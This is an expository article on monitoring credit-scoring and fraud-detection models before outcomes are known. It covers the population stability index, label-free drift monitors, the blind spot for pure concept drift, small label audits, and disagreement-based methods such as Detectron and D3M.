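### Bins and multiple features

The choice of bins can determine the result. Du Pisanie and Visagie take ten bins of 10% each and change their shares to 5%, 15%, 5%, 15% and so on, which gives a PSI of 0.275, in the highest band. If the bank merges each pair of neighbouring bins, each new bin holds 20% of customers before and after the change, and the PSI is zero. Tom (2022) adds in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability* that the index ignores the order of the bins. A move from the safest bin to the next one can therefore count as much as a move to the riskiest.

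If a bin is empty in one sample but not in the other, the PSI is infinite. This happened in a simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues when a few customers fell into a previously empty bin for very large balances, although the underlying distribution had not changed. The formula that Potgieter and colleagues use skips bins without current customers, while the procedure in Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* merges an undersized last bin with its neighbour. A bank can compare PSI values over time only if it keeps the same bins and the same rules for handling them.

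Banks also compute the index for many features at once, which produces more false alarms, as repeated checking does. If ten independent features each have a 5% false alarm rate, at least one will trigger a false alarm in 40% of reviews. With 200 customers in each sample and a fixed threshold of 0.10, at least one false alarm is almost certain. A simple correction is to divide the permitted false alarm rate by the number of features. For ten features and two samples of 10,000, this raises the threshold from 0.0034 to 0.0047.

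Even a correct alarm on a feature may be a poor guide to risk. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated a scorecard with ten attributes and 10,000 customers. In one scenario, customers held more credit cards with other providers, which raised their estimated risk, but had made fewer credit enquiries, which lowered it. The PSI was 0.20 for cards and just under 0.10 for enquiries, yet the average default probability barely moved, from 9.9% to 9.7%. In another scenario, six attributes each shifted by about five percentage points, and the average default probability rose to 10.7%, although none of the six had a PSI above 0.025. Applying the index to the predicted default probabilities did not help, because it was lower in the second scenario (0.006) than in the first (0.019).

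### The case for the index

The PSI remains popular for practical reasons. It is easy to compute, since the bank needs only the reference shares and a count of current customers in each bin. It also works for categories without a natural order, such as phone, online and branch applications, where the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is hard to use. A bank that keeps its bins fixed can follow the index from quarter to quarter, and a steady rise from 0.02 to 0.08 may deserve attention even though it crosses no threshold.

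Auditors and managers can also understand a single number with three colour-coded bands. Banks must explain their models to non-technical audiences, as du Pisanie and colleagues stress, and they see some merit in both rules of thumb and formal tests. The fixed bands are easiest to defend for large portfolios. With tens of thousands of customers, sampling error is negligible, so the bands reflect the size of a change, which matters more to the bank than its statistical significance. The limits of 0.10 and 0.25 are arbitrary, but a bank could test them against its own past data to see which index values preceded a loss of accuracy.

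Like other label-free detectors, the index misses concept drift that leaves the mix of customers unchanged. It can also rise when risk has not changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that enters the market and checks everyone's credit record. Every customer then has one more enquiry on file, so the model scores them as riskier.

### Banks' responses to a high reading

Published accounts describe the usual responses to a high PSI in general terms. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) writes that a high PSI may lead a bank to investigate the cause or prompt an audit by the US Federal Reserve. According to du Pisanie and Visagie, a bank that finds an intolerable deviation must develop a new scorecard or make an adjustment that justifies keeping the old one. They add that new scorecards are expensive and slow to build, so banks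 prefer to keep existing ones for a long time. Potgieter and colleagues report which of the South African provider's portfolios turned amber or red, but not what the provider did about them.

None of these responses reduces the lender's reliance on the model while staff look for the cause or build a replacement. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes steps that do. Depending on severity and the type of decision, a lender would add manual review, switch to a more conservative lending policy, refer the model to a review committee, or roll it back fully. A high PSI alone would justify only the mildest of these, because PSI can rise without any increase in risk. A lender could reasonably respond by sending more borderline applications to loan officers, and wait for evidence of errors before switching the model off.

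## Monitoring loan and fraud models before outcomes are known

A lender that waits for evidence of errors before switching off a model may wait for years. According to Solozobov, the outcome of a consumer loan takes 12 to 36 months to emerge. Card fraud is discovered sooner because customers report payments they didn't make, but disputes and investigations can still take 30 to 180 days to settle whether a payment was fraudulent. The time between making a decision and learning its true outcome is called label delay. With a delay of one year, a lender that makes 5,000 loans a week will make 260,000 before it learns how the first ones turned out.

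In two preprints from April 2026, Solozobov, an independent researcher, examined what firms can detect before outcomes are known. One uses 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018 on the US platform Lending Club. The other uses 590,540 online payments from IEEE-CIS, a public fraud detection dataset. Both studies replay old data, so their results did not affect any real loans or payments.

### Four monitors and a composite score

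In the loan study, a logistic regression trained on loans from 2008 scores the loans of each later year. Four monitors then check the inputs and scores without using labels.

| Monitor | Quantity measured | Threshold | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score PSI | Change in the distribution of predicted default risk | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| Feature PSI | Change in inputs such as income, debt and loan amount | 0.25 | 1/3 |
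| Prediction entropy | Average uncertainty of the predictions | 0.50 | 1/4 |
| Confidence KS | Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between past and current confidence | 0.15 | 1/4 |

For a predicted default probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 50%.

Each monitor is either on or off, and the composite score adds up the weights of those that are on. Feature PSI and entropy together give 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.583. Confidence KS raises the total to 0.833, and score PSI brings it to 1.000. In Solozobov's scheme, low severity calls for closer monitoring, and critical severity calls for a model review or fallback. The PyPI page for the accompanying software, *Governance Drift Toolkit*, lists five responses in sequence: monitor, alert, escalate, fall back and roll back.

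The score is a sum of positive weights, so it must rise whenever another monitor switches on. Its steady rise from 0.583 to 1.000, which Solozobov counts among the main findings, is therefore not evidence that the score measures harm.

### Eleven years of Lending Club loans

The table shows some of the readings without any artificial drift.

| Year | Default rate | Score PSI | Feature PSI | Entropy | Confidence KS | Composite |
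|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13% | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.611 | 0.069 | 0.583 |
| 2010 | 13% | 0.052 | 1.001 | 0.618 | 0.090 | 0.583 |
| 2011 | 15% | 0.243 | 1.402 | 0.641 | 0.152 | 0.833 |
| 2012 | 16% | 0.489 | 1.647 | 0.701 | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| 2013 | 16% | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| 2016 | 24% | 0.697 | 1.388 | 0.716 | 0.297 | 1.000 |
| 2018 | 25% | 0.759 | 1.958 | 0.707 | 0.303 | 1.000 |

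The composite reached its maximum in 2012 and stayed there, so it could not show any later change. Severity jumped from low to critical in 2011 because confidence KS exceeded its threshold by 0.002. A lender that had tied a fallback level to critical severity would have stayed at that level for the next eight years. Solozobov calls the design a stress test, since a real lender would have replaced its 2008 model long before 2018.

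The entropy monitor was triggered from the start, and it would probably be triggered for many healthy models too, because its threshold applies to the current level of entropy rather than the change since 2008. A loan with a predicted default risk of 11% has an entropy of 0.50, and one with a 15% risk has 0.61, so even a perfectly accurate model of moderately risky loans would trigger the monitor permanently.

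The raw readings don't track risk any better. Between 2013 and 2016, the default rate rose from 16% to 24%, while all four readings fell. A higher default rate doesn't prove that the model got worse. The study's evaluation metrics also don't include the model's accuracy, so they don't show which readings accompanied real errors.

Solozobov also injected three kinds of artificial drift. Covariate drift added random noise to income, debt-to-income ratio and revolving credit use. The noise's standard deviation grew from 0.3 times the feature's own in 2009 to 2 times from 2013 onward. Mixed drift combined the same noise with flipped default labels for 2% to 20% of loans. Pure concept drift flipped 3% to 25% of the labels and left the features unchanged.

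The noise raised feature PSI by up to 1.84 and score PSI by up to 0.92. It changed the composite only in 2011, from 0.833 to 1.000, because it activated no additional monitors in the other years. In 2013, the noise lowered the entropy and confidence readings. Solozobov measured these effects by comparing the noisy data with the same data without noise, which a lender wouldn't have in practice.

Mixed drift produced exactly the same readings as covariate drift, and pure concept drift produced the same readings as no injected drift. These matches were inevitable because the monitors never use the labels. Solozobov presents them as a check that no label had leaked into the calculation.

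### Fraud data

The fraud study trains a logistic regression on the first 30 days of payments and monitors the next five 30-day windows. Its monitors cover score distribution, feature drift and uncertainty. Their readings feed into a "sufficiency" score, which rates whether a firm has enough evidence to rely on its model:

S = A · (0.2 C + 0.3 F + 0.3 R + 0.2 P)

C is the share of decisions with known outcomes, F the freshness of the labels, R the model's reliability and P the similarity between current and original data. The factor A lowers the total if C or R is too low. Solozobov considers a score of 0.8 sufficient and a score below 0.5 a possible reason for extra review, escalation or fallback. C and F make up half the weight and depend only on the number and age of the labels, so the score falls even when nothing has drifted.

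Drift counts as detected if it lowers the score by more than 0.05 compared with the same window without injected drift. The table compares the score based on the monitors with the score based on true labels.

| Injected drift | Windows with detection | Score from monitors, last window | Score from labels, last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Covariate | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
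| Mixed | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Concept, features unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

The monitors detected covariate and mixed drift in every window, but they scored covariate drift as more severe even though the labels showed that mixed drift did more damage. Mixed drift scored lower because Solozobov had added less noise to the features in that case. A fallback scheme based on this score would have restricted the model more under covariate drift, the less harmful of the two.

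The perfect detection rate also shows little about how well the method detects faint shifts that a firm would struggle to notice, because covariate drift pushed feature PSI to between 12.9 and 15.1, more than fifty times the threshold of 0.25. The concept drift scenario is artificial too. Solozobov relabelled fraudulent payments as legitimate until the fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%, which also changed the base rate, whereas a bank mostly fears new fraud that its model misses.

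The fraud model was weak from the start, with an F1 score of 0.133 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of frauds caught. A model that caught 60% of frauds and raised about 12 false alarms for each correct alert would score about the same. Solozobov kept the model simple on purpose, to test the monitoring rather than the model.

Solozobov acknowledges that the study did not validate how scores are mapped to actions. The loan study did not test this either, so there is no evidence yet that a composite of 0.833 is the right point for a fallback. The two studies had consistent results on which kinds of drift the monitors can detect, but they share an author, a toolkit and a method of injecting drift, so neither is an independent replication of the other.

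### Proof of the blind spot

No cleverer choice of monitors could have detected the pure concept drift. Suppose a monitor receives n cases and calculates any statistic T from the inputs and the model's outputs:

T = t(X₁, f(X₁), …, Xₙ, f(Xₙ))

The model f is fixed, so its outputs depend only on the inputs, and T is a function of X₁ to Xₙ alone. If the joint distribution of these inputs is the same before and after the drift, then T has the same distribution too. For any threshold c,

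P(T > c after the drift) = P(T > c before the drift) = α,

where α is the false alarm rate. The chance of detecting the drift therefore equals the chance of a false alarm. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per month will signal in 5% of stable months and in 5% of disastrous ones. Combining many monitors doesn't help, because a composite of such statistics is itself a function of the inputs.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants rent their homes and half own them, and 8% of renters and 2% of owners default. Mortgage rates then rise, and 12% of owners default. The overall default rate doubles from 5% to 10%. But the lender still receives the same applications and the model still rates owners at 2%, so all four of Solozobov's monitors give the same readings as before.

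Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, tested this limit by pooling estimates of a model's errors over 10,000 images. The pooled signal separated drifted from normal data with an AUROC of 0.955 when Sanderink corrupted the images, but exactly 0.500, or chance level, when only the labels changed.

The proof applies only when the joint distribution of the inputs stays the same, which is a strict condition. If fraudsters start sending bursts of similar payments, each payment may look ordinary, but a suitable monitor could detect the changed pattern across payments. Real concept drift also often comes with some change in the inputs. A recession, for example, lowers both applicants' incomes and their ability to repay at a given income. A label-free monitor can then raise an alarm, but its reading measures the change in incomes, not the number of extra defaults.

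### Disagreement between models

In the fraud study, Solozobov rates disagreement between models as moderately able to detect concept drift. In the loan study, Solozobov suggests that when models disagree more but the features haven't drifted, concept drift or manipulation by fraudsters is the more probable explanation. Neither study tested this idea. It also contradicts the fraud study's statement that no combination of monitors that work without labels can detect concept drift if the inputs and the model's confidence stay the same.

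If two models f and g disagree on 4% of applications, that figure estimates P(f(X) ≠ g(X)), which involves the application's features X but not the outcome Y. If default risk triples but the applications stay the same, both models give the same answers as before and the figure stays at about 4%. Disagreement can rise if fraudsters combine features in a new way that checks on individual features miss, but then P(X) has changed. It can also rise if the firm retrains one of the models on recent outcomes, but then the information comes from the new labels.

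### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Confidence-based performance estimation uses a model's predicted probabilities to estimate its accuracy. Suppose a model has scored four borrowers and predicts default whenever the estimated risk is above 50%. The last two columns show what happens if the borrowers' true risks are higher than the model's estimates.

| Estimated default risk | Prediction | Estimated chance of being correct | True default risk after drift | True chance of being correct |
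|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Repays | 98% | 6% | 94% |
| 10% | Repays | 90% | 25% | 75% |
| 30% | Repays | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| 80% | Defaults | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Average | | 84.5% | | 76% |

The method estimates an accuracy of 84.5% without labels. The estimate is right on average if the model is calibrated, meaning that 10% of borrowers given a 10% chance of default do default, and likewise for every other predicted chance. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives a short proof for classifiers that screen content for safety. Let S be the estimated chance that a prediction is correct, and let A be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Calibration means that E[A | S] = S, and averaging both sides gives E[A] = E[S].

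The method has an advantage over the PSI because it estimates accuracy, while the PSI only measures change. The estimate falls if more applicants resemble the third borrower, whose case is hard to call, and rises if more resemble the first. A lender can therefore tell harmful changes in its customers from harmless ones, as long as the ratings stay calibrated for the new mix.

Concept drift breaks the calibration. In the last two columns, accuracy has dropped to 76%, but the model's probabilities haven't changed, so the estimate is still 84.5%. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) lists the absence of concept drift among the method's assumptions and reports that estimates were less accurate in preliminary tests on other datasets with concept drift. Other versions of the method have the same weakness. For example, *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring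 with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes one that sets a confidence threshold on labelled data and then estimates accuracy as the share of current cases above it, which also depends only on the inputs.

### A retrospective audit of loans from 2016

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three types of model on Lending Club loans from 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, with AUROC values between 0.62 and 0.66, but they lost calibration. Across ten groups of 2016 loans sorted by predicted risk, the predicted and actual default rates differed by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. A lender that used these probabilities to estimate its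 models' accuracy would have relied on outdated numbers.

The protocol is meant to show whether such a model needs recalibration or retraining. It checks the model's performance and calibration on the new loans, checks the relation between each feature and default, and compares the old model with one trained on the new loans. The researchers also alter some labels on purpose to see whether this comparison responds. They fixed the thresholds and seven decision rules, A to G, before interpreting any results. Under rule B, if a single shift applied to all predictions removes most of the calibration error, the main problem is the base rate, and the lender should try recalibration before retraining. Under rule D, if the error remains and a model trained on new data does much better, the lender should retrain the model or escalate the case.

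The 2016 loans fit rule B. Models trained on them improved the AUROC by only 0.008 to 0.016, below the limit of 0.02 for a small gap, and the single shift removed 64% to 93% of the calibration error. However, the comparison responded clearly only when the researchers altered 9.2% of the labels, and only for one of the three model types, so subtler concept drift could have gone unnoticed. The cause of the higher default rate is also uncertain because the dataset leaves out loans that were still running, which may have changed the mix of outcomes in later years. Shoeibi and colleagues, like Solozobov, did not test whether their recommended actions work.

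This audit needs final outcomes, so a lender could do it only after the 2016 loans had ended. The remaining remedies give some information sooner.

### Small audits of recent decisions

A firm can have investigators establish the true outcome for a random sample of recent decisions. The sample must be large enough to separate a real rise in errors from chance. If the usual error rate is p₀ and the firm wants to detect a rise to p₁, it needs about

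n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

cases, where z_α and z_β come from the normal distribution and depend on the false alarm rate and the desired chance of detection. For a rise from 5% to 8%, with 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.645 and 0.842, and n is about 383.

Suppose the firm rounds this up to 400 cases. It should expect 20 errors if nothing has changed and 32 if the error rate has reached 8%. An alarm at 28 errors or more has a false alarm rate of about 5% and detects the rise about four times in five. To cut false alarms to 1% and raise the chance of detection to 90%, the firm needs about 810 cases. These figures assume the firm knows its usual error rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample of the same size, it needs about 830 cases in each sample instead of the original 383.

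Fraud audits need larger samples because fraud is rare. At a fraud rate of 3.5%, a random sample of 400 payments contains about 14 frauds, far too few to estimate the share that the model catches. Finding 400 frauds would require a sample of more than 11,000 payments. Investigators can save work by checking more of the suspicious payments and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They should still include some payments that the model rates as safe, since concept drift can lead to unnoticed errors among them.

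Solozobov suggests checking labels more often than every 30 days, but calls this a provisional hypothesis. The figure comes largely from an assumption about how quickly old labels lose their value, and would differ for other products.

Audits are less useful for loans than for card payments. An investigator can ask a cardholder today whether a payment was genuine, but cannot find out whether a borrower will default next year. An audit of recent loans can still reveal false income statements or stolen identities.

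### Early outcomes and challenger models

Lenders can watch early outcomes instead, as the invented lender did with missed first payments. A payment firm can estimate total fraud from the cases that customers report within days. If customers normally report 40% of frauds within two weeks, 60 early reports suggest a total of 150. But if a new banking app has raised the share of early reports to 60%, the true total is only 100, and the firm would be reacting to a problem that doesn't exist. Early reports may also come mostly from obvious frauds, in which case the firm would learn little from them about subtle ones.

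Sanderink tested monitors for a model that ranks stocks by their expected returns over 20 trading days. A monitor that used partial outcomes, measured before the 20 days ended, raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days sooner than one that averaged completed outcomes. This result comes from a simulation on past prices of at most 100 US companies.

A challenger model is a second model that a firm trains on recent labels and runs alongside the one in use. If the challenger predicts new outcomes clearly better, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, though a larger training set could also explain the gap. The comparison works well for fraud, where some labels arrive within weeks. A lender can train a challenger only on loans that are at least a year old, unless the model predicts early missed payments instead of default.

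### Fallback when labels are scarce

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* describes a way to link small audits to fallback levels. The controller requests labels for a random sample of recent cases, calculates the error rate and adds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as more labels arrive. The model may operate normally only while the total stays below a set limit. Above the limit, the system abstains or passes cases to people, and it can then restore an earlier model or retrain the current one. Monitors that do not use labels affect how many labels the controller requests, but their results cannot establish that the model is safe.

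The margin is large when there are few labels, so the controller restricts the model when evidence is missing. Solozobov's composite instead lets a model under pure concept drift keep its authority as long as its inputs look normal. The controller almost eliminated operation above the error limit in tests on two image datasets and one artificial data stream. Nobody has yet shown that it works for loans. It would have to keep a loan model restricted for a year or more until the first labels arrived, or rely on early outcomes.

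## Disagreement between models as a sign of failure

A monitor that doesn't use labels cannot detect pure concept drift, but it might still distinguish harmful from harmless covariate shift. The PSI reacts to both. Disagreement between models may be a more selective signal. It is the share of new cases on which models that were equally accurate on the original data make different predictions.

### Why equally accurate models diverge

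Training data rarely determine a single model. Suppose nearly all of a lender's past borrowers with high incomes had also been in their jobs for many years. A model that relies on income and one that relies on years in the job then make almost the same predictions. If young engineers with high incomes and new jobs start to apply, the first model approves them and the second refuses. The lender can't tell from past loans which model is right, because hardly any went to such borrowers.

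In the invented example below, the lender uses model A, and models B and C were just as accurate on past loans. R stands for repayment and D for default.

| Case | Model A | Model B | Model C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | R | R | R |
| 2 | R | R | R | R |
| 3 | D | D | D | D |
| 4 | R | R | R | R |
| 5 | D | D | D | D |
| 6 | R | D | R | D |
| 7 | R | D | D | D |
| 8 | D | D | R | R |
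| 9 | D | R | D | D |
| 10 | R | R | R | D |

At least one alternative model disagrees with A on cases 6 to 9, and A is wrong on three of these four. On the other six cases, all the models agree, and A is wrong only on case 10. Disagreement therefore identifies three of A's four errors.

When there are only two possible outcomes and two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. For any two models f and h,

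error(f) + error(h) = P(f ≠ h) + 2 · P(both wrong).

For A and B, this gives 40% + 30% = 30% + 2 × 20%. Without labels, the lender can measure only the disagreement, P(f ≠ h). If two models disagree on 30% of cases, their average error is at least 15%, but it could be much higher if they often make the same mistakes. Disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. If A handles the new applicants well and the alternatives don't, disagreement rises even though the lender's decisions are as good as before.

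### Detectron

Independently trained models may rely on the same pattern in the data and so agree even where that pattern no longer holds. Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), trains models to disagree. It needs the deployed model f, the labelled training data and a small batch of unlabelled new cases. It trains another classifier, called a critic, to predict the training labels correctly while contradicting f on the new batch.

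The critic can freely contradict f on new cases that the training data barely cover, but it can't contradict f on cases that resemble the training cases without also making errors on similar training cases. Accuracy on the training data takes priority over disagreement. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, give the weight on disagreement as about 1/N for N training cases, so contradicting f on the whole new batch is worth about as much as avoiding a single training error.

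Detectron trains several critics in turn, each on the cases where the earlier ones still agree with the model f. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one critic contradicts f. This rate is above zero even without drift, because critics can overfit a small batch. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure 100 times on batches of the same size, drawn from held-out cases from the original population, and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting rates. For example, if 95 of the 100 runs have at most two contradicted cases in a batch of ten, four contradicted cases in a new batch of ten trigger an alarm.

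However, every new batch requires more training. The operator must also keep the training data available wherever the monitor runs, which privacy rules may forbid for patient records.

### Sampling alternatives instead of training them

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), a method that needs less computation. It trains a neural network whose last layer gives a normal distribution of scores for each class instead of a single score. The distribution's average gives the deployed model's prediction, and random draws from it give alternative predictions without retraining.

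To set the threshold, D3M takes a random batch of m held-out cases, whose labels it doesn't need. It makes 5,000 draws, each with one predicted class per case, and calculates how often each draw differs from the deployed model. It then keeps the highest of these rates:

φ = maxₖ (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

Here ȳᵢ is the deployed model's prediction for case i, ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the prediction in draw k, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. D3M repeats this for 1,000 batches. With a permitted false alarm rate α of 10%, the threshold is the 90th percentile of the 1,000 values of φ. In deployment, D3M calculates φ the same way for m new cases and raises an alarm if the value reaches the threshold.

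Suppose a model is 95% confident in each of ten predictions. A typical draw differs from the model on at most one of them. Among 5,000 draws, the one that differs most usually does so on four predictions and sometimes on five, so φ is 0.4 or 0.5. If drift lowers the model's confidence to 85%, φ rises to 0.6 or 0.7.

The alternatives in D3M are less independent than the word "disagreement" suggests. D3M makes the draws for each case separately, and a setting called the temperature controls how varied they are. At a temperature of 1, which Nguyen and colleagues used for three of their four datasets, the chance that a draw contradicts the deployed model on a case with features x is

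P(ŷ ≠ ȳ | x) = 1 − p(ȳ | x),

where p(ȳ | x) is the deployed model's own confidence in its prediction. D3M then measures much the same thing as confidence-based performance estimation, and it won't detect errors that the model makes with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the draws mostly agree with the average prediction, because only the last layer varies.

### Detection rates

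Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with Detectron and other methods on three public datasets where a known shift lowers accuracy. In the heart disease data, the model learns from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and is then applied to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 new photographs that closely match those in the older CIFAR-10 collection, but many models do slightly worse on them. In Camelyon17, the model learns from images of lymph node tissue from three hospitals and is tested on images from another.

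The table shows how often four of the methods raised an alarm, at a nominal false alarm rate of 10%. The independent networks differ only in their random starting values, and a test compares how uncertain their predictions are on old and new cases. The shift classifier is trained to tell new cases from old ones, so it reacts to any change in P(X).

| Dataset | New cases | D3M | Detectron | Independent networks | Shift classifier |
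|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% | 15% |
| | 20 | 25% | 57% | 32% | 51% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% | 64% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40% | 37% | 33% | 3% |
| | 20 | 45% | 54% | 52% | 4% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 68% | 4% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 89% | 97% | 14% | 11% |
| | 20 | 93% | 100% | 26% | 59% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% | 82% | 59% |

Detectron and D3M detected the change in photographs, which the shift classifier almost always missed. But with 50 heart patients, the shift classifier beat both. With 20 heart patients, D3M's detection rate also varied widely, averaging 25% with a standard deviation of 28 points across ten runs. With batches of 200, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifted batches in all three datasets.

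The results for D3M are probably too favourable. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly for how well they detected the shifts being tested, but an operator can't tune a monitor on a shift that hasn't happened. They also counted only runs with less than 10% false alarms on fresh, unshifted data, and don't say how many runs they discarded. An operator could at least apply the same false-alarm limit, since unshifted data are available before deployment.

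Small batches make the false alarm rate hard to control. In the example with ten predictions at 95% confidence, φ is 0.4 in about 73% of batches and 0.5 in nearly all the rest. The 90th percentile is therefore 0.5, and an alarm set to go off at 0.5 or above would go off falsely in about 27% of batches.

### False alarms under harmless shift

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether D3M avoids raising an alarm when a shift does not harm the model's performance, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted death within 14 days, as in the Toronto study by Subasri and colleagues. They trained it on records up to mid-2017 and used D3M to monitor it in batches of 200 patients from each half-year between 2018 and 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other methods.

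This evidence is weaker than the evidence on detection. The paper shows the false alarm rates only in a graph. The graph's caption gives a significance level of 5%, but the text gives 10% for all experiments. An appendix describes the change over time as harmful, which contradicts the main text. Half-year periods can also hide short disruptions like the one Subasri and colleagues found only with a 14-day window.

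Nguyen and colleagues also created a harmful shift in the same records. They trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Every method detected the change, so the test was too easy to show whether disagreement works better than simpler signals.

### What the guarantee covers

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that searches all models whose error on the original population is low enough. Let ε_p be the highest disagreement between f and any of these models on the original population, and ε_q the highest on the new one. The idealised monitor tests whether ε_q > ε_p. The proof assumes two classes, independent cases and an unchanged relation between inputs and outcomes.

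Under these assumptions, if disagreement doesn't rise, the false alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If ε_q exceeds ε_p, the monitor detects the shift with high probability given enough new cases. It needs fewer cases when the shift is larger or the deployed model is more accurate. But if a harmful shift doesn't raise ε_q above ε_p, the detection rate stays about as low as the false alarm rate, however many cases arrive. This can happen with a poorly trained model, because many alternatives already disagree with it on the original population.

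The guarantee defines a harmless shift as one that doesn't raise disagreement, which isn't the same as one that doesn't raise error. Nguyen and colleagues try to connect the two with a lemma that more disagreement implies more error if the disagreement between f and an alternative h rises by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε bounds the models' original error, and κ bounds how much the shift can change the probability of any event. But "f and h disagree" is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, and the lemma's condition can never be met.

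The proof of the converse is sound. If error rises and the true relation between inputs and outcomes is among the permitted models, then that relation is an accurate alternative that disagrees with f more than before. Higher disagreement is therefore a reason to suspect harm, but it doesn't prove it. If the lender's model is right about the young engineers and an alternative is wrong, the guarantee does not rule out a false alarm.

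### A flaw in how critics learn to disagree

Detectron's critics have a different weakness in how they are trained. Ideally, a critic would maximise the number of new cases on which it contradicts f, minus a penalty for training errors. These counts change in jumps, but neural networks learn by following gradual changes, so Detectron replaces the counts with smooth loss functions. Marchant and colleagues proved that these losses are not Bayes consistent, meaning that a critic can minimise them perfectly and still miss much of the possible disagreement.

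The cause of the problem is easy to derive for cases of a single type on which f is correct. Let a be their frequency in the training data and b their frequency in the new batch, multiplied by the weight on disagreement. Contradicting f costs a and gains b, so the critic should do so whenever b > a. With K classes, however, Detectron's smooth loss is

−a log p_f − b/(K − 1) · Σ log p_c,

where p_f is the probability that the critic gives to f's class and the sum runs over the other classes c. The loss is lowest when

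p_f = a/(a + b) and p_c = b/((K − 1)(a + b)).

The critic picks the class with the highest probability, so it contradicts f only if b > (K − 1)a. This rule is right for two classes. With five classes and b = 3a, the critic should contradict f, but it gives f's class a probability of 25% and each other class 18.75%, so it agrees with f.

The original heart disease records grade the disease from 0 to 4, which makes five classes. Nguyen and colleagues merged grades 1 to 4 into one class. This leaves two classes, so the mismatch disappears. If a hospital wanted to predict the exact grade, b would have to exceed 4a before the critic contradicted f, so Detectron could miss disagreement that a better critic would find.

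The flaw leads to missed detections but shouldn't cause extra false alarms, because Detectron sets its threshold by training critics in the same flawed way on unshifted data. Marchant and colleagues designed a consistent replacement and report that it improved detection of harmful covariate shift. In the related task of putting an upper bound on a model's error, their loss found more disagreement than earlier losses in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. The flaw doesn't affect D3M, because D3M doesn't train critics.

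### Predicting the model's own errors

A label-free monitor can also use a second model to predict where the deployed model fails. The operator runs the deployed model on labelled cases and trains the second model to recognise which predictions were wrong. The average of the second model's predictions on new cases estimates the current error rate. The operator can compare this estimate with a tolerance, such as five percentage points, whereas disagreement methods only raise an alarm.

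The main difficulty in training an error predictor is finding enough errors. A model that is 99% accurate makes only about 100 errors on 10,000 labelled cases. Designers of a camera system that reads speed signs can produce more by adding blur, rain or darkness to labelled images and recording which signs the system misreads. Suppose the error predictor learns that the system misreads 2% of clear images and 20% of blurred ones. If the share of blurred images rises from 10% to 40%, the estimated error rate goes up from 3.8% to 9.2%.

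But the predictor learns only from the kinds of damage the designers thought of. If snow covers half of a sign in an otherwise sharp image, the predictor may treat the image as clear and predict a 2% error rate.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method with estimates from a trained error predictor. The alarms are only as trustworthy as the predictor. If it underestimates the errors on a new kind of case, a valid test on its estimates can still miss the shift.

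### Agreement on a wrong answer

All three models in the ten-case example predicted that borrower 10 would repay, and all three were wrong. Models can share this kind of error because they learned from the same incomplete data. If no past borrower worked in an industry that is now collapsing, none of the models will have learned that its workers are risky. Training critics may help, since a critic can contradict f on these applicants and still fit the training data. But it helps only if the available features identify these applicants.

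Models can also agree because they all have the same simple form. If the lender considers only models in which a higher income always means a lower risk, all of them will approve applicants with extremely high stated incomes, even if many of these figures are forged. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related trade-off. Simple models have less room to disagree on new cases, so a monitor may raise no alarm, while very flexible models can disagree after almost any shift.

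A fault in the data supply can mislead every model at once. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. The join that matches subscribers to their listening records fails and enters zero activity for some of them. Models that rely on these records will probably agree that those subscribers are about to leave, although many still listen every day.

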